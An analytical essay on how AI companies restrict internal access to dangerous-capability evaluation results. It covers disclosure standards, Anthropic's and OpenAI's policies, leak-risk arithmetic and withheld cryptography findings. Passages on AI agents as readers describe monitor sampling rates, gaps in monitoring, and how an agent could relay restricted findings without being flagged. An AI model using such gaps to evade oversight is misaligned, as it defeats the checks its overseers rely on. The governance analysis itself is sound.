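OpenAI published the verdict while it was still tightening security around the model. A thief could have learned from the announcement that Astra was worth stealing and that some of the work on it was not yet up to standard. OpenAI evidently thought the benefits of openness outweighed this risk, though its motives may have been mixed. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* describes two companies preparing to go public while trying to reassure both investors and governments.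 A company under different pressures might publish later, and limiting who inside the company knew the verdict would then matter for longer.

The September disclosures contain better examples of attention hazards than the verdict does. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one attempt in twelve therefore got past the model's own refusals. An attacker could infer from this that persistence might work, but not what to type. OpenAI also disclosed that Astra had found two previously unknown flaws during a test built from 20 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. OpenAI was still notifying the software's maintainers at the time. A careful reader could guess roughly where to look for two flaws that probably had no fix yet, which narrows a search far more than the word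 "Critical" does.

### What STREAM asks companies to disclose

OpenAI could announce "cannot rule out" without stating what result would have ruled the capability out. In August 2025, McCaslin and colleagues proposed STREAM, a standard under which developers would report that information. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat, the construction and grading of the test, elicitation, the model's performance, a human or other baseline, and interpretation. A report earns one point for fully meeting a criterion, half a point for meeting only its minimum requirement, and nothing otherwise.

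Several of STREAM's criteria would help a colleague as much as an outsider. A report should identify the kind of attacker the test concerns, the version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the prompts, tools and computing limits that testers used. It should normally give the highest score as well as the average, since one dangerous answer can matter more than many harmless ones. The company should also disclose what evidence would have changed its conclusion, how long staff had to consider the results and whether they disagreed. STREAM grades only the reporting, so a poor test can earn full marks if the company describes it completely.

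McCaslin and colleagues prefer redacting hazardous details to saying nothing about them. Their sample question is about how to enhance a pathogen, with the pathogen, trait and genes blanked out. The sample answer omits four protocol steps but gives their total length, about 600 words, and a note lists the question's difficulty as 54th percentile. Readers learn how demanding the test is without seeing the protocol.

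If even a redacted version would reveal too much, the company can share the details only with an independent third party without losing points, as long as it publishes that party's statement about them. This is a sensible compromise, though the quality of the statement depends on the party's access, expertise and time.

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, all of which predate the standard: OpenAI's for o3, Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they list, 16 were partly met by at least one report and seven were met by none. The seven included an example question, full details of elicitation and the conditions that would have falsified the company's conclusion. The risk of helping an attacker might explain the first two omissions but can't easily explain the third, because knowing what result would have changed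 a company's conclusion tells an attacker very little.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, is more cautious. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, from March 2025, sorts the parts of a biology evaluation into three tiers. High-level findings and methods are generally public. Full threat models, detailed methods and detailed analysis go only to trusted networks, such as government agencies, other developers and selected researchers. Specific weaknesses in a model stay private until the developer fixes them or a set period passes, for example 12 months. Many of the experts the Forum consulted wanted elicitation methods in the public tier, but the group could not reach a consensus, so the Forum put those methods in the middle tier. STREAM asks companies to publish elicitation methods in detail unless they are sensitive.

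Under the Forum's scheme, the tier can also depend on what the test found. Some experts want more openness when a company claims its model lacks an ability, so that outsiders can check the claim. If a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may publish little beyond the overall level of risk. This is a reasonable protection against misuse, but it means outsiders have the least evidence about the most capable models.

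Neither scheme specifies who inside a company may read which information. The Forum would share a model's weaknesses with parties for whom the information is "decision relevant". That standard resembles need-to-know, but the Forum lists the developer as a single party, even though a developer can have thousands of employees.

### Restrictions that have nothing to do with misuse

Companies also restrict results for reasons unrelated to attackers. The first is contamination, where test questions get into a model's training data and the model can recall answers instead of working them out. OpenAI suspected that contamination had inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so it built the private set of 20 V8 flaws, all of which became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Since the flaws were already public, concern about misuse is a poor explanation for keeping the set internal. For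 biology, OpenAI obtained unpublished laboratory measurements, including the effects of 411 single changes to a human protein called SHP2.

Preventing contamination requires almost no limit on who reads the test questions, as long as the text never reaches the training data. The company mainly has to control where people paste it. Reed and colleagues add that a company can publish one example question and keep most of the benefit of a private test.

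A training team that knows what a test rewards can also tune a model to it without copying any questions. To guard against this, OpenAI used a separate attacker model, which had produced no training data, to write half the prompts in each of its fixed jailbreak tests. The issue is sensitive enough that OpenAI revised the system card six days after publication to clarify which alignment tests it had built after training. To limit this risk, a company should exclude the people who train the model, however senior or trusted they are, but a new recruit on the alignment team can read everything. The drawback is that training staff often know the most about why a model behaves oddly. A company can reduce this drawback by showing them the test after retiring it.

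Trade secrets need the opposite limit, since a company can share them with all its staff but not with rivals. But some confidential material belongs to other organisations, and contracts with them could restrict access further. For example, Astra's biology tests use data from Velocity Bio and a test that Dyno Therapeutics developed.

Legal duties can deny access even to a fully trusted engineer with the right job. McCaslin and colleagues give a sample passage in which an imaginary company explains why it did not compare its model with human experts. The test covered knowledge subject to US export controls, so every participant would have had to be a "US person", a category that covers citizens, permanent residents and some others. Approval for each technical area would have taken 6 to 12 months.

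Similar concerns may affect sharing between organisations. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, describes a working group that wants to improve how evaluators validate their biology tests (NTI, 2026). Its members will not exchange "technical data or technology", a phrase that echoes export-control law. They also will not share benchmark content, evaluation data or troubleshooting guidance for particular models.

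A company could have several reasons to restrict an unpublished virology question whose answer corrects a laboratory protocol. To prevent misuse, it might show the answer only to the biology testers and a few reviewers. Preventing contamination requires keeping the text out of training data, but not keeping it from any person. The risk of tuning the model to the test excludes the training team, trade secrecy excludes outsiders, and export rules, if they apply, exclude some employees by nationality. A file marked only "restricted" doesn't show which of these reasons applies, so staff will tend to apply all of them. Whoever lifts the restriction also needs to know the reasons for it, because retiring the test removes the objection to the training team but leaves the answer as hazardous as before.

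## Who inside AI companies may see results now

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules on what their employees may read from dangerous-capability evaluations. The rules mainly cover reports and summaries, so they affect who learns a verdict and its reasoning more than who can read a transcript. Anthropic's rule is more detailed, and the company has rewritten it twice since spring 2025.

### How Anthropic arrived at 200 readers

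In version 2.1 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from March 2025, Anthropic promised its "regular-clearance staff" only summaries of two internal reports, with highly sensitive information redacted. The Capability Report covered what a model could do, and the Safeguards Report covered the protections around it. A subset of staff would get minimally redacted versions of both reports so that they could point out technical safety problems. The promise did not specify the size of this subset or who would choose it, and the policy's glossary had no entry for "regular clearance".

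Six weeks later, Anthropic repeated that promise word for word in version 2.2 but changed a footnote about insiders. Version 2.1 had covered all employees who might try to steal a model's weights, except highly sophisticated ones whom a state had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 also excluded anyone who had access to the systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. Anthropic explained that the biological threat involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than a theft. The few employees capable of theft therefore made little difference to the risk.

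In 2025, then, the company limited what most staff could read even though it judged that its best-placed insiders added little danger. The two positions are compatible because a report is much easier to leak than a set of weights, but the company may have been worried about more than misuse. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still includes a non-binding plan from October 2024 for several clearance levels, data classification and separate permissions for each role. The only examples it gives of the data to be protected are training techniques and hyperparameters (the settings for a training run), which competitors would want at least as much as terrorists would.

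Version 3.0, from February 2026, replaced the two documents with the Risk Report, and Anthropic promised to share the final, unredacted text with its regular-clearance staff. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, limited access to that text. Anthropic now shares it with at least 200 employees and gives all regular-clearance staff a minimally redacted version. It said that some information might be important to the risk assessment and also sensitive enough to merit "greater internal compartmentalization", especially as the company grows. Ordinary employees can still expect to see more than in 2025, when Anthropic promised them only a summary.

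### Why a minimum reverses need-to-know

Need-to-know limits readers to those whose work requires access, which could be one person. For special access programmes, the US order also requires agencies to keep the number reasonably small. Anthropic's rule sets a minimum of 200 readers and no maximum. If only 60 employees needed an unredacted Risk Report for their work, the company would still have to give it to 140 more.

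This should help with two of the problems that need-to-know creates. Whoever distributes the report has to reach a quota, so refusing a colleague is no longer the safe choice. Employees also receive the report without first having to know that it would be useful to them, which makes unforeseen uses possible. Anthropic also wants employees who don't otherwise need the report for their work to keep watch on the company. It expects those who read the full text to object if the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher couldn't judge the company's conclusions.

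As a company grows, a fixed number of readers is less likely to include someone who would spot an error. Suppose that three employees would each recognise an error in a redacted passage, and that Anthropic picked its 200 readers at random. The chance that at least one of the three would be among the readers is 27% in a company of 2,000 people and about 12% in a company of 5,000. Anthropic would presumably choose better than at random, so the choice of readers matters more than the number. But the policy doesn't specify how to choose them, and 200 people from a single division would satisfy it.

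Anthropic earlier chose readers by the kind of work they did. The public versions of its *2025 pilot risk report* (2025) and its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6 both have redactions. Anthropic made the redacted text of both reports available to its internal Stress-Testing Team and to "technical employees of Anthropic more broadly". It also asked reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. "Technical employees" is a loose category, but it at least tends to include people who could find a mistake. A better rule might combine the two approaches and require some readers from each safety team.

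### What the promise leaves out

Even an unredacted report may omit much of what the tests produced. Anthropic's subject experts draft the Risk Report, and the policy does not require them to include transcripts or harmful output. They have good reason to leave these out, since at least 200 people will read the report. Setting a high minimum number of readers for the report could therefore push the most dangerous material into files that have no such minimum. That is sensible for most readers, but a reviewer who doubts a score would lack the evidence to check it.

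Risk Reports also cover less than the company tests. The thresholds in version 3.4 concern chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and automated research. They do not include cyberattacks. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, the blogger Mowshowitz calls it odd to exclude cyber from the core threats. In 2025, Anthropic had planned to document notable cyber results alongside its Capability Reports. An employee who reads a full Risk Report today might still learn little about an evaluation like the Firefox test.

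Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the report can describe the company as it stood up to 30 days earlier. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it publishes a separate analysis, but the promise to staff covers only Risk Reports, and only their final versions. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each report and make the final judgement on whether the risk assessment is adequate. By the time a reader finds an error in the final version, these two officials may already have made that decision.

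Employees who comment on a draft are more likely to change the outcome. In 2025, Anthropic generally used internal feedback to improve its future methods, though it expected to seek comments before deciding high-stakes issues. Since version 3.0, the two decision-makers have received internal feedback before approving a report, and then pass it to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes. But the wording about who gives the feedback has become weaker. In version 3.0, Anthropic wrote that "separate internal reviewers" would look for weak methods and missing evidence. In version 3.4, it plans only to "solicit comprehensive internal feedback", which could come from the drafting team's close colleagues. Anthropic may still use separate reviewers, but the policy no longer requires them.

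The rules on redaction have a similar gap. Anthropic lists four grounds for it: legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The same non-exhaustive list applies to the public version and the version for regular-clearance staff. Public safety can reasonably justify withholding a laboratory protocol from either audience, but intellectual property is a poor reason to withhold a training method from employees, unless the company fears that they will take it to their next job.

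For the public version, Anthropic promises to disclose every redaction and tries to give a brief reason. It makes no such promise for the staff version, so employees might not notice that a passage is missing. Marking the cuts would reveal very little and would be easy, because the company already does it for the public.

Anthropic's stated grounds for redacting its risk reports have also changed slightly. In the *Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic redacted text that would "directly increase misuse-related risk" or reveal commercial information without enough public benefit to justify it. The risk report for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, omits "directly". The change may be only stylistic, but read literally, it lets Anthropic withhold a description of a weak test as well as a working recipe.

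### OpenAI's summaries on request

Under the 2025 Preparedness Framework, any OpenAI employee may request a summary of test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations on capability levels and safeguards. OpenAI may limit this access for highly sensitive information. The rule is more open than need-to-know because employees don't have to show that they need the summary. But they still have to ask, and people tend to ask only when they already suspect that a result is relevant to their work.

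A summary can also leave out important details. An employee who saw only Astra's 63% on the biology test would have no reason to suspect that the score passed the warning line when refusals were counted differently.

The Safety Advisory Group sees far more than other staff because it receives the full Capabilities and Safeguards Reports. It also decides whether the framework applies in doubtful cases and can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or attempts by outside experts to misuse the model. Because the group receives both biology and cyber results, its members are in effect cleared for every category in Bell and LaPadula's model and can compare results across them.

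That is valuable, but the company then depends on what reaches the group. Staff compile the automated test results together with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". If they miss a fault in a test, they won't report it, and the group will see the score without a caveat. A colleague on another team might recognise the fault from a transcript, but in the framework the company promises ordinary employees only the summary. The group can still catch a weak argument and ask for more tests when the evidence looks thin, but it is less able to catch a faulty score.

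OpenAI records the reports that the group receives and the group's decision and reasoning, so someone could later reconstruct why the company went ahead. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Astra has since reached that threshold, so the arrangements for such models may now differ from those in the 2025 text.

OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and it continues to use the Preparedness Framework for its own approach to the most serious risks. Before deploying a model, the company draws on the advisory group's recommendations to document why the remaining risks are acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that conclusion. This record would be useful to a reviewer on another team because it identifies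 in advance what evidence would count against the conclusion.

The framework's most specific access controls are for model weights, which OpenAI protects with encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs. It describes access in general only as "tightly managed". Its examples of critical assets include weights, training data and customer data, but not evaluation results. The company's incident plan is more promising for sharing information. When staff identify a possible safety incident, they follow procedures for judging its severity and notifying the appropriate internal teams. A team can therefore learn of a problem without asking, provided someone has recognised it as an incident.

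### Upper limits on readers

OpenAI has also used a stricter limit. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company used "information tenting" to protect new models and algorithms from theft, allowing only employees briefed on a sensitive project to discuss it. One complaint was that staff had access to "everything or nothing".

The complaint describes a compartment with no internal divisions, where people inside could see more than their task required and people outside could see nothing, even the parts that would have been harmless to share. This arrangement lacks the "specific" test that makes need-to-know precise. It also makes work harder for people who work across projects. If a biology result about an unreleased model carries both a biology label and a project label, a biology specialist from outside the project can't read it, however well they know the subject. They also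 can't easily use their right to request a summary if they don't know the model exists.

The newspaper's account was about products and algorithms, so it is not evidence that OpenAI kept evaluation results inside tents. But a company that hides a model from most of its staff until shortly before release will in practice also hide the early results, at the stage when a correction would be easiest.

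Meta's 2025 *Frontier AI Framework* limited access to the model itself. If a model reached the high-risk threshold, Meta planned to limit access to a core research team, and at the critical threshold to a small number of experts. Such a limit constrains review even if the company shares the results freely, because employees without access to the model can't rerun a test when they doubt its score.

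Companies that sign the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) agree to give the people responsible for managing severe risks the resources they need, including access to information and knowledge. Like a need-to-know rule, this ties access to a person's job, but it requires the company to inform that person rather than merely allowing it to. OpenAI describes its Frontier Governance Framework as the public summary of the framework that the code requires, so this duty should apply at OpenAI. It would not clearly help an engineer who understands the test software but has no formal responsibility for risk.

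### AI agents as readers

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their access rules for employees, but AI agents now do much of the companies' work. An agent that searches internal documents can read a restricted report even though it isn't an employee, then pass on what it found to someone without access to the report.

The engineer who builds filters against hacking requests belongs to the cyber and safeguards categories, but not to bio. Her company gives the whole safeguards team one agent, which can search all three categories. When she asks it why the filters have been failing, it reads the transcript of the biology failure and explains the trick to her. She has learned what the transcript contains without opening it, and the access log shows only the agent reading a file it was allowed to read.

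The company can prevent this by letting the agent use only the access that it and the user have in common. Suppose that the user has level L₁ and categories C₁, the agent has level L₂ and categories C₂, and the record has level L′ and categories C′. The agent may read the record for that user only if

min(L₁, L₂) ≥ L′ and C₁ ∩ C₂ ⊇ C′.

The engineer and the agent share access only to cyber and safeguards results, so the agent can't open the biology transcript for her. If she and a colleague who has access only to biology and safeguards results ask the agent a question together, all three share only safeguards access. The agent could then use the general summary of how often the filters fail, but not the software exploit or the biology transcript.

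Restricting an AI agent to the categories its user may see protects the compartments but gives the agent the same blind spots as its user. An agent with access to every category might notice that one software fault had lowered the scores in both biology and cyber tests, but a restricted agent would miss it, as would any single team. An agent that remembers earlier conversations may also reveal to one employee something it learned while helping another.

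Published policies address AI agents mainly as possible saboteurs. Anthropic recommends that all developers use compartments, restrictions and code review to limit opportunities for sabotage by models that could do serious damage inside a company, but it writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its own plan for such models is to describe their behaviour and its monitoring in Risk Reports. OpenAI lists restricted permissions as one possible basis for arguing that a misaligned model could not cause harm. Such restrictions could also stop an agent from reading a file it shouldn't, but neither company presents them as rules about who may learn an evaluation result.

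Anthropic relies heavily on monitoring what agents do. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a rud.is blog post about that report, one AI monitor reads 25% of the potentially consequential actions that agents take through the most common coding tools, but only 0.2% of other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. A second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers review about 50 cases a week by hand. Anthropic also reports extending its monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents.

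The monitors check for deception, sabotage, attempts to weaken security and attempts to escape observation, among other things. The list, which Mowshowitz reproduces, does not specifically include an agent telling a user something the user has no right to know. An agent that answers the engineer's question deceives nobody and does what its user wants, so a monitor might well not flag it. Sampling makes detection even less likely. If the answer fell into the traffic that Anthropic samples at 0.2%, that monitor would check about one such answer in 500.

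Monitoring also increases the number of people and models that see results. A monitor checking an agent that has opened a biology transcript has to read some of the same material, and so does the researcher who reviews the case. Before its models can automate research, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Under Bell and LaPadula's rule, such a log would be labelled with every category in the company, and hardly anyone could read it. Anthropic would have to exempt the people and models that do the monitoring, which would give them some of the widest access in the company.

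In one case in the August 2026 report, the readers to exclude may be AI models themselves. Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring has gaps and can be disabled in simple ways. According to rud.is, only the unredacted version gives the specific weaknesses. Anthropic had asked several models to guess the most important weaknesses, and none of them named the redacted ones. The redaction is easy to justify, because a future model could learn the details if they were published and the report were included in its training data.

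But at least 200 employees are entitled to the unredacted text, and people at the company routinely use AI to read documents. If one of those employees asked an agent to summarise the report, the agent would read the passages that the company wants to keep from its models. The Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule against this. Anthropic may have internal controls that prevent it, though the company has not always known what its agents could reach. Mowshowitz's outline of the August report includes a case of unmonitored and unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources. He also notes that models in an evaluation had unintended internet access, which the company discovered only in a later review.

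Excluding AI from the evidence altogether would also deprive a company of useful criticism. Anthropic's August report included a review of the document by Claude. According to Mowshowitz, Claude shared his concern that alignment tests can mislead when a company knows in advance what it will measure. Companies want this kind of criticism from cross-team review, and an AI reviewer can provide it without adding another person who might leak. But Claude was commenting on evidence about Claude models, and Anthropic itself warns that once AI systems do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, the company must consider whether they have manipulated the evidence. An AI reviewer is therefore useful alongside human readers but does not justify having fewer of them.

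### The rules compared

The table covers the written rules and the reported practice of tenting. "Minimum" means the company must inform at least certain people, and "maximum" means it may inform only certain people.

| Rule | Who sees the verdict | Who sees the full report | Who decides on the risk | Minimum or maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, versions 2.1 and 2.2 (2025) | Regular-clearance staff, in a redacted summary | A subset of staff, with minimal redactions | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Minimum for the summary; no number for the report |
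| Anthropic, version 3.0 (February 2026) | Regular-clearance staff | Regular-clearance staff, unredacted | The same two people; the board and the Trust must also approve if the case rests heavily on comparison with other developers' risks | Minimum |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | All regular-clearance staff, in a minimally redacted report | At least 200 employees, unredacted | As in version 3.0 | Minimum |
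| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Any employee who requests a summary, with limits for highly sensitive information | Safety Advisory Group | Leadership, on the group's recommendation | Minimum for the summary; no number for the report |
| OpenAI's tents, as reported in 2025 | People read in to the project, if the verdict stays inside the tent | The same people, on the same condition | Not part of the reported practice | Maximum |
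| EU Code of Practice (2025) | People responsible for managing the risk | The same people, as far as their job requires | The company, through the roles it assigns | Minimum |

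## Whether restricting results slows misuse

The need-to-know rule should prevent some leaks, but only those by people who lose access. A company can roughly estimate the benefit of a shorter list of readers with simple arithmetic. That estimate doesn't cover how long the result would stay secret without a leak, since someone with a similar model may find the same thing independently.

### How the risk grows with the number of readers

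Suppose that N people can read an evaluation result and that each has a chance p of leaking it in a given year. One reader keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. If the readers act independently, all of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose each reader independently has a 0.1% chance of leaking the results in a given year, a figure invented for illustration. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 2% with 20 readers, 18% with 200 and 86% with 2,000. The 18% figure corresponds to Anthropic's minimum of 200 readers for its unredacted Risk Report.

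For a short list, the chance of a leak is close to N times p, so halving the list roughly halves the risk. Cutting a long list from 2,000 readers to 1,000 only lowers the chance from 86% to 63%, because even the shorter list will probably produce a leak. Time has the same effect as extra readers, so 200 people keeping a secret for two years are as likely to leak it as 400 people keeping it for one. Short-lived secrets are therefore much easier to keep. OpenAI published test scores for Astra 25 days after its first announcement about it, and the chance of a leak from 200 such readers over 25 days is only 1.4%.

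In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016), the physicist David Robert Grimes tried to estimate p, the chance that any one person who knows a secret will expose it in a given year. He used three secrets that had come out: the National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the FBI's use of unsound forensic evidence, and the Tuskegee study, in which doctors left Black men's syphilis untreated. For each, he estimated how many people could have revealed the secret and how many years passed before it emerged, then solved for p. His answers ranged from about 4 in a million for PRISM to about 245 in a million for the FBI case.

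Critics objected that Grimes had looked only at secrets that got out, which makes people seem more likely to leak than they are. His headcounts have the opposite effect. For PRISM, he used 30,000 people, roughly the NSA's entire workforce, most of whom presumably knew nothing about the programme. If only 1,000 knew, the same method gives a leak rate per person about 30 times higher. AI companies also differ from the NSA in ways that could matter a lot. For example, an engineer who leaks a company document is less likely to go to prison. Grimes's numbers are therefore useful mainly for showing how uncertain p is.

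The formula also assumes that readers leak independently, and espionage breaks that assumption. A foreign intelligence service doesn't wait for a random reader to get careless. It looks for someone with excellent access who is angry or in debt, or it breaks into that person's computer. Let s be the chance that it succeeds with one of the few people who would keep their access however short the list became. The chance of a leak is then

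1 − (1 − s)(1 − p)^N.

The last column of the table sets s at 10%, which is as invented as the 0.1%.

| Readers | p = 0.1% | Grimes's FBI rate | Grimes's PRISM rate | p = 0.1%, s = 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 2% | 0.5% | 0.01% | 12% |
| 200 | 18% | 5% | 0.1% | 26% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 39% | 0.8% | 88% |

If a determined spy is after the results, cutting the list from 200 readers to 20 roughly halves the risk instead of dividing it by nine, and no further cut can bring it below 10%. Once the list is down to a few dozen readers, a company would probably do better to protect those readers' accounts and watch for unusual copying than to keep cutting the list.

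The formula can also overstate the chance of a leak because it assumes that employees act independently. If many employees object to the same decision, several may leak in one year and nobody in the years around it. For the same average p, the chance of at least one leak in a given year is then lower than the table suggests, especially for long lists.

### What four leakers needed to know

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, worked at Los Alamos on implosion, the method of squeezing a plutonium core until it explodes. In 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a description of the plutonium bomb. Much of what he passed on was his own work or closely tied to it, so even a perfectly enforced need-to-know rule could not have kept it from him. Stricter limits might have kept him from learning about other people's work at the laboratory's colloquia. The failure was in vetting, because British security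 officers cleared him despite having information about his communist past.

In 2010, Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 American diplomatic cables, along with military records. Manning's job did not require cables from embassies all over the world, but the network let anyone in that position search and copy them. The State Department responded by cutting the military network off from its cable database, so analysts who had used the database properly also lost access.

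Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira both ran computer systems as part of their jobs. Snowden's administrator access let him reach files about programmes he didn't work on. Teixeira, an airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted intelligence about the war in Ukraine to an online chat group in 2022 and 2023. His superiors had noticed him taking notes from intelligence reports and told him to stop looking for material unrelated to his job, but nobody enforced the need-to-know rule that already forbade this. He kept his access, and the Air Force's inspector general later found that people in his unit who knew about his behaviour had failed to report it properly.

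Stricter enforcement might have stopped these last three, or at least reduced what they took. A limit on bulk copying, for example, would probably have caught Manning while still letting analysts open the occasional cable from elsewhere. At an AI company, a biology tester is in Fuchs's position, and an engineer who maintains the servers that store the transcripts is in Snowden's. The company can encrypt the transcripts so that the engineer can't read them but colleagues on other safety teams still can.

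Four cases are too few to show how common each type of leaker is. All four are also leakers whom the authorities identified, and a spy who copies only what he needs for his job is harder to notice than someone who downloads a whole database. Leakers like Fuchs may therefore be more common than the known cases suggest.

### The attacks that Anthropic published in July

A secret can also be lost when someone else discovers the same thing. Some of the best recent evidence on how quickly this happens comes from cryptography, where AI models began finding flaws in the underlying mathematics in 2026.

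Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (28 July 2026) describes two attacks found with Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company had not released to the public. One was against HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a US standards competition and had survived two years of expert review. Mythos Preview found a hidden symmetry in HAWK's mathematics and used it to cut the work of breaking the smallest version from 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The search took 60 hours and cost about $100,000.

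The other attack was against AES, the cipher that protects much of the world's data. The variant studied scrambles its input in 10 rounds, and researchers often attack shortened versions to gauge its safety margin. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a 7-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attacker would still need the victim to encrypt 2^105 messages of the attacker's choosing, far too many to be practical.

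Anthropic published a paper on each attack, demonstration code for HAWK, and the reasoning that led to the model's main idea for the AES attack. It had told HAWK's designers in June and given advance copies to government and industry partners. Publishing did little harm in this case because nobody was using HAWK to protect real data, the AES attack doesn't work on the full cipher, and the standards competition exists so that people can find flaws before anyone depends on the winner.

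The account also gives some evidence of how easily someone else could have found the attacks. The cryptographer Matthew Green notes on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the HAWK attack uses no fundamentally new mathematics and mostly extends tools that experts already knew. The researcher who guided the model wasn't an expert in that branch of cryptography. Luck also seems to have played a part, since one of the AI agents working on HAWK rejected the crucial idea as infeasible and a second agent made it work. Another team with the same model might have found the attack in a day or missed it entirely.

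The model at first refused to try AES, on the grounds that nobody could improve on the existing attacks, but it tried after a few short prompts to look for something new. An outsider who hears that a rival's model has broken a particular cipher gets the same encouragement. They know that the search can succeed, so they will keep funding it after they would otherwise have given up. An announcement can therefore speed up rediscovery even if it contains no usable detail.

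Checking a result can take longer than finding it. Mythos Preview found the AES improvement in about a week, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident in it. This delay should slow down a rival, but not in the cases that matter most. A criminal could only use an attack that runs, and running it shows whether it works. The HAWK attack, for example, recovers a key when run against a weakened version of HAWK.

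Anthropic ended the July post by asking what researchers should do if a model found a flaw that immediately affected systems in use. By October at the latest, the company had a finding that raised this question.

### The weakness that Anthropic and OpenAI withheld

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that they had "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet". The findings came from dangerous-capability evaluations, in which both companies were testing what unreleased models could do. The companies had promptly told the US government, which on 2 December urged a faster move to newer standards that the weaknesses do not affect. They did not consider the weaknesses an immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and published neither the methods nor the exact dates of discovery.

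Two days later, the New York Times reported that Anthropic had known about the weakness since at least October and that OpenAI had replicated the finding in November, as relayed in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption* (Tangermann, 2026). If Anthropic discovered the weakness in October, OpenAI followed between a day and two months later. The gap could be longer, because "at least October" allows for an earlier date.

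The word "replicate" also fits awkwardly with "separately found". OpenAI's researchers may not have known there was anything to find, or they may have heard that Anthropic had something and gone looking. In the second case, the interval would be a poor guide to how long a well-kept secret lasts, and news of the discovery would have reached the company best placed to repeat it.

The two companies produced another near-tie that month. On 23 November, Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain algebraic quantities are to compute, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the techniques look similar. The proofs establish different numerical bounds, which suggests that the companies worked separately. But OpenAI may have finished earlier and published only when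 it saw Anthropic's proof, so the release dates don't show how close together the discoveries were. Both companies also had good reason to try a famous problem, and a rival would take longer to reach a result that nobody had thought to look for.

Anthropic and OpenAI are also unusually alike, with comparable models and very large computing budgets. For misuse, the interval that matters is how long a hostile government or criminal group would take to reach the same result. *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?* (Wang, 2026) estimates that a Chinese model will find it in a few months to a year. This is a blogger's guess, though the joint statement also warns that American laboratories are not the only ones.

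Wang's main theory is that the NSA already knew of the weakness in 2015, when it dropped 256-bit elliptic curves from its list of approved methods and kept 384-bit ones. (Elliptic-curve cryptography protects web browsing, messaging and crypto wallets, and the New York Times identified a weaker form of it as the system affected.) If this is right, human mathematicians worked for about eleven years without exposing the weakness, and it came out soon after AI models started looking. The NSA said publicly that quantum computers made elliptic curves a poor long-term investment. Wang finds that explanation unconvincing, but it is hard to rule out.

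### What leaked and what did not

The companies seem to have kept the method secret, at least from the public, but they had much less success hiding that it existed. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* mentions vague social media posts by employees and researchers who said they had seen findings. According to *Cryptography rumors are getting more specific* (Cook, 2026), the talk took about two weeks to go from "encryption is broken" to the precise claim that a new attack leaves an N-bit elliptic-curve key with only N/3 bits of security, where experts had assumed N/2.

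If the unconfirmed N/3 figure is right, a 256-bit key would drop from 128 bits of security to about 85. Each bit doubles the attacker's work, so the key would be nearly nine trillion times easier to break. Cook roughly estimates that breaking one key would still cost between $10 million and $1 billion in energy. If the figure is right, it also means that outsiders learned the target and the size of the improvement on the day the companies first admitted finding anything.

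A company that tells people which systems are safe can hardly avoid hinting at which are not, so reassurances also narrowed the search. bloomingbit's *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026) relays a Financial Times report, based on two people familiar with the matter, that the work did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. The joint statement then excluded the new post-quantum standards and Anthropic's recent papers on lattices, another branch of cryptography, which left few widely used public-key systems. Official interim advice still allowed 384-bit elliptic curves, which was another hint.

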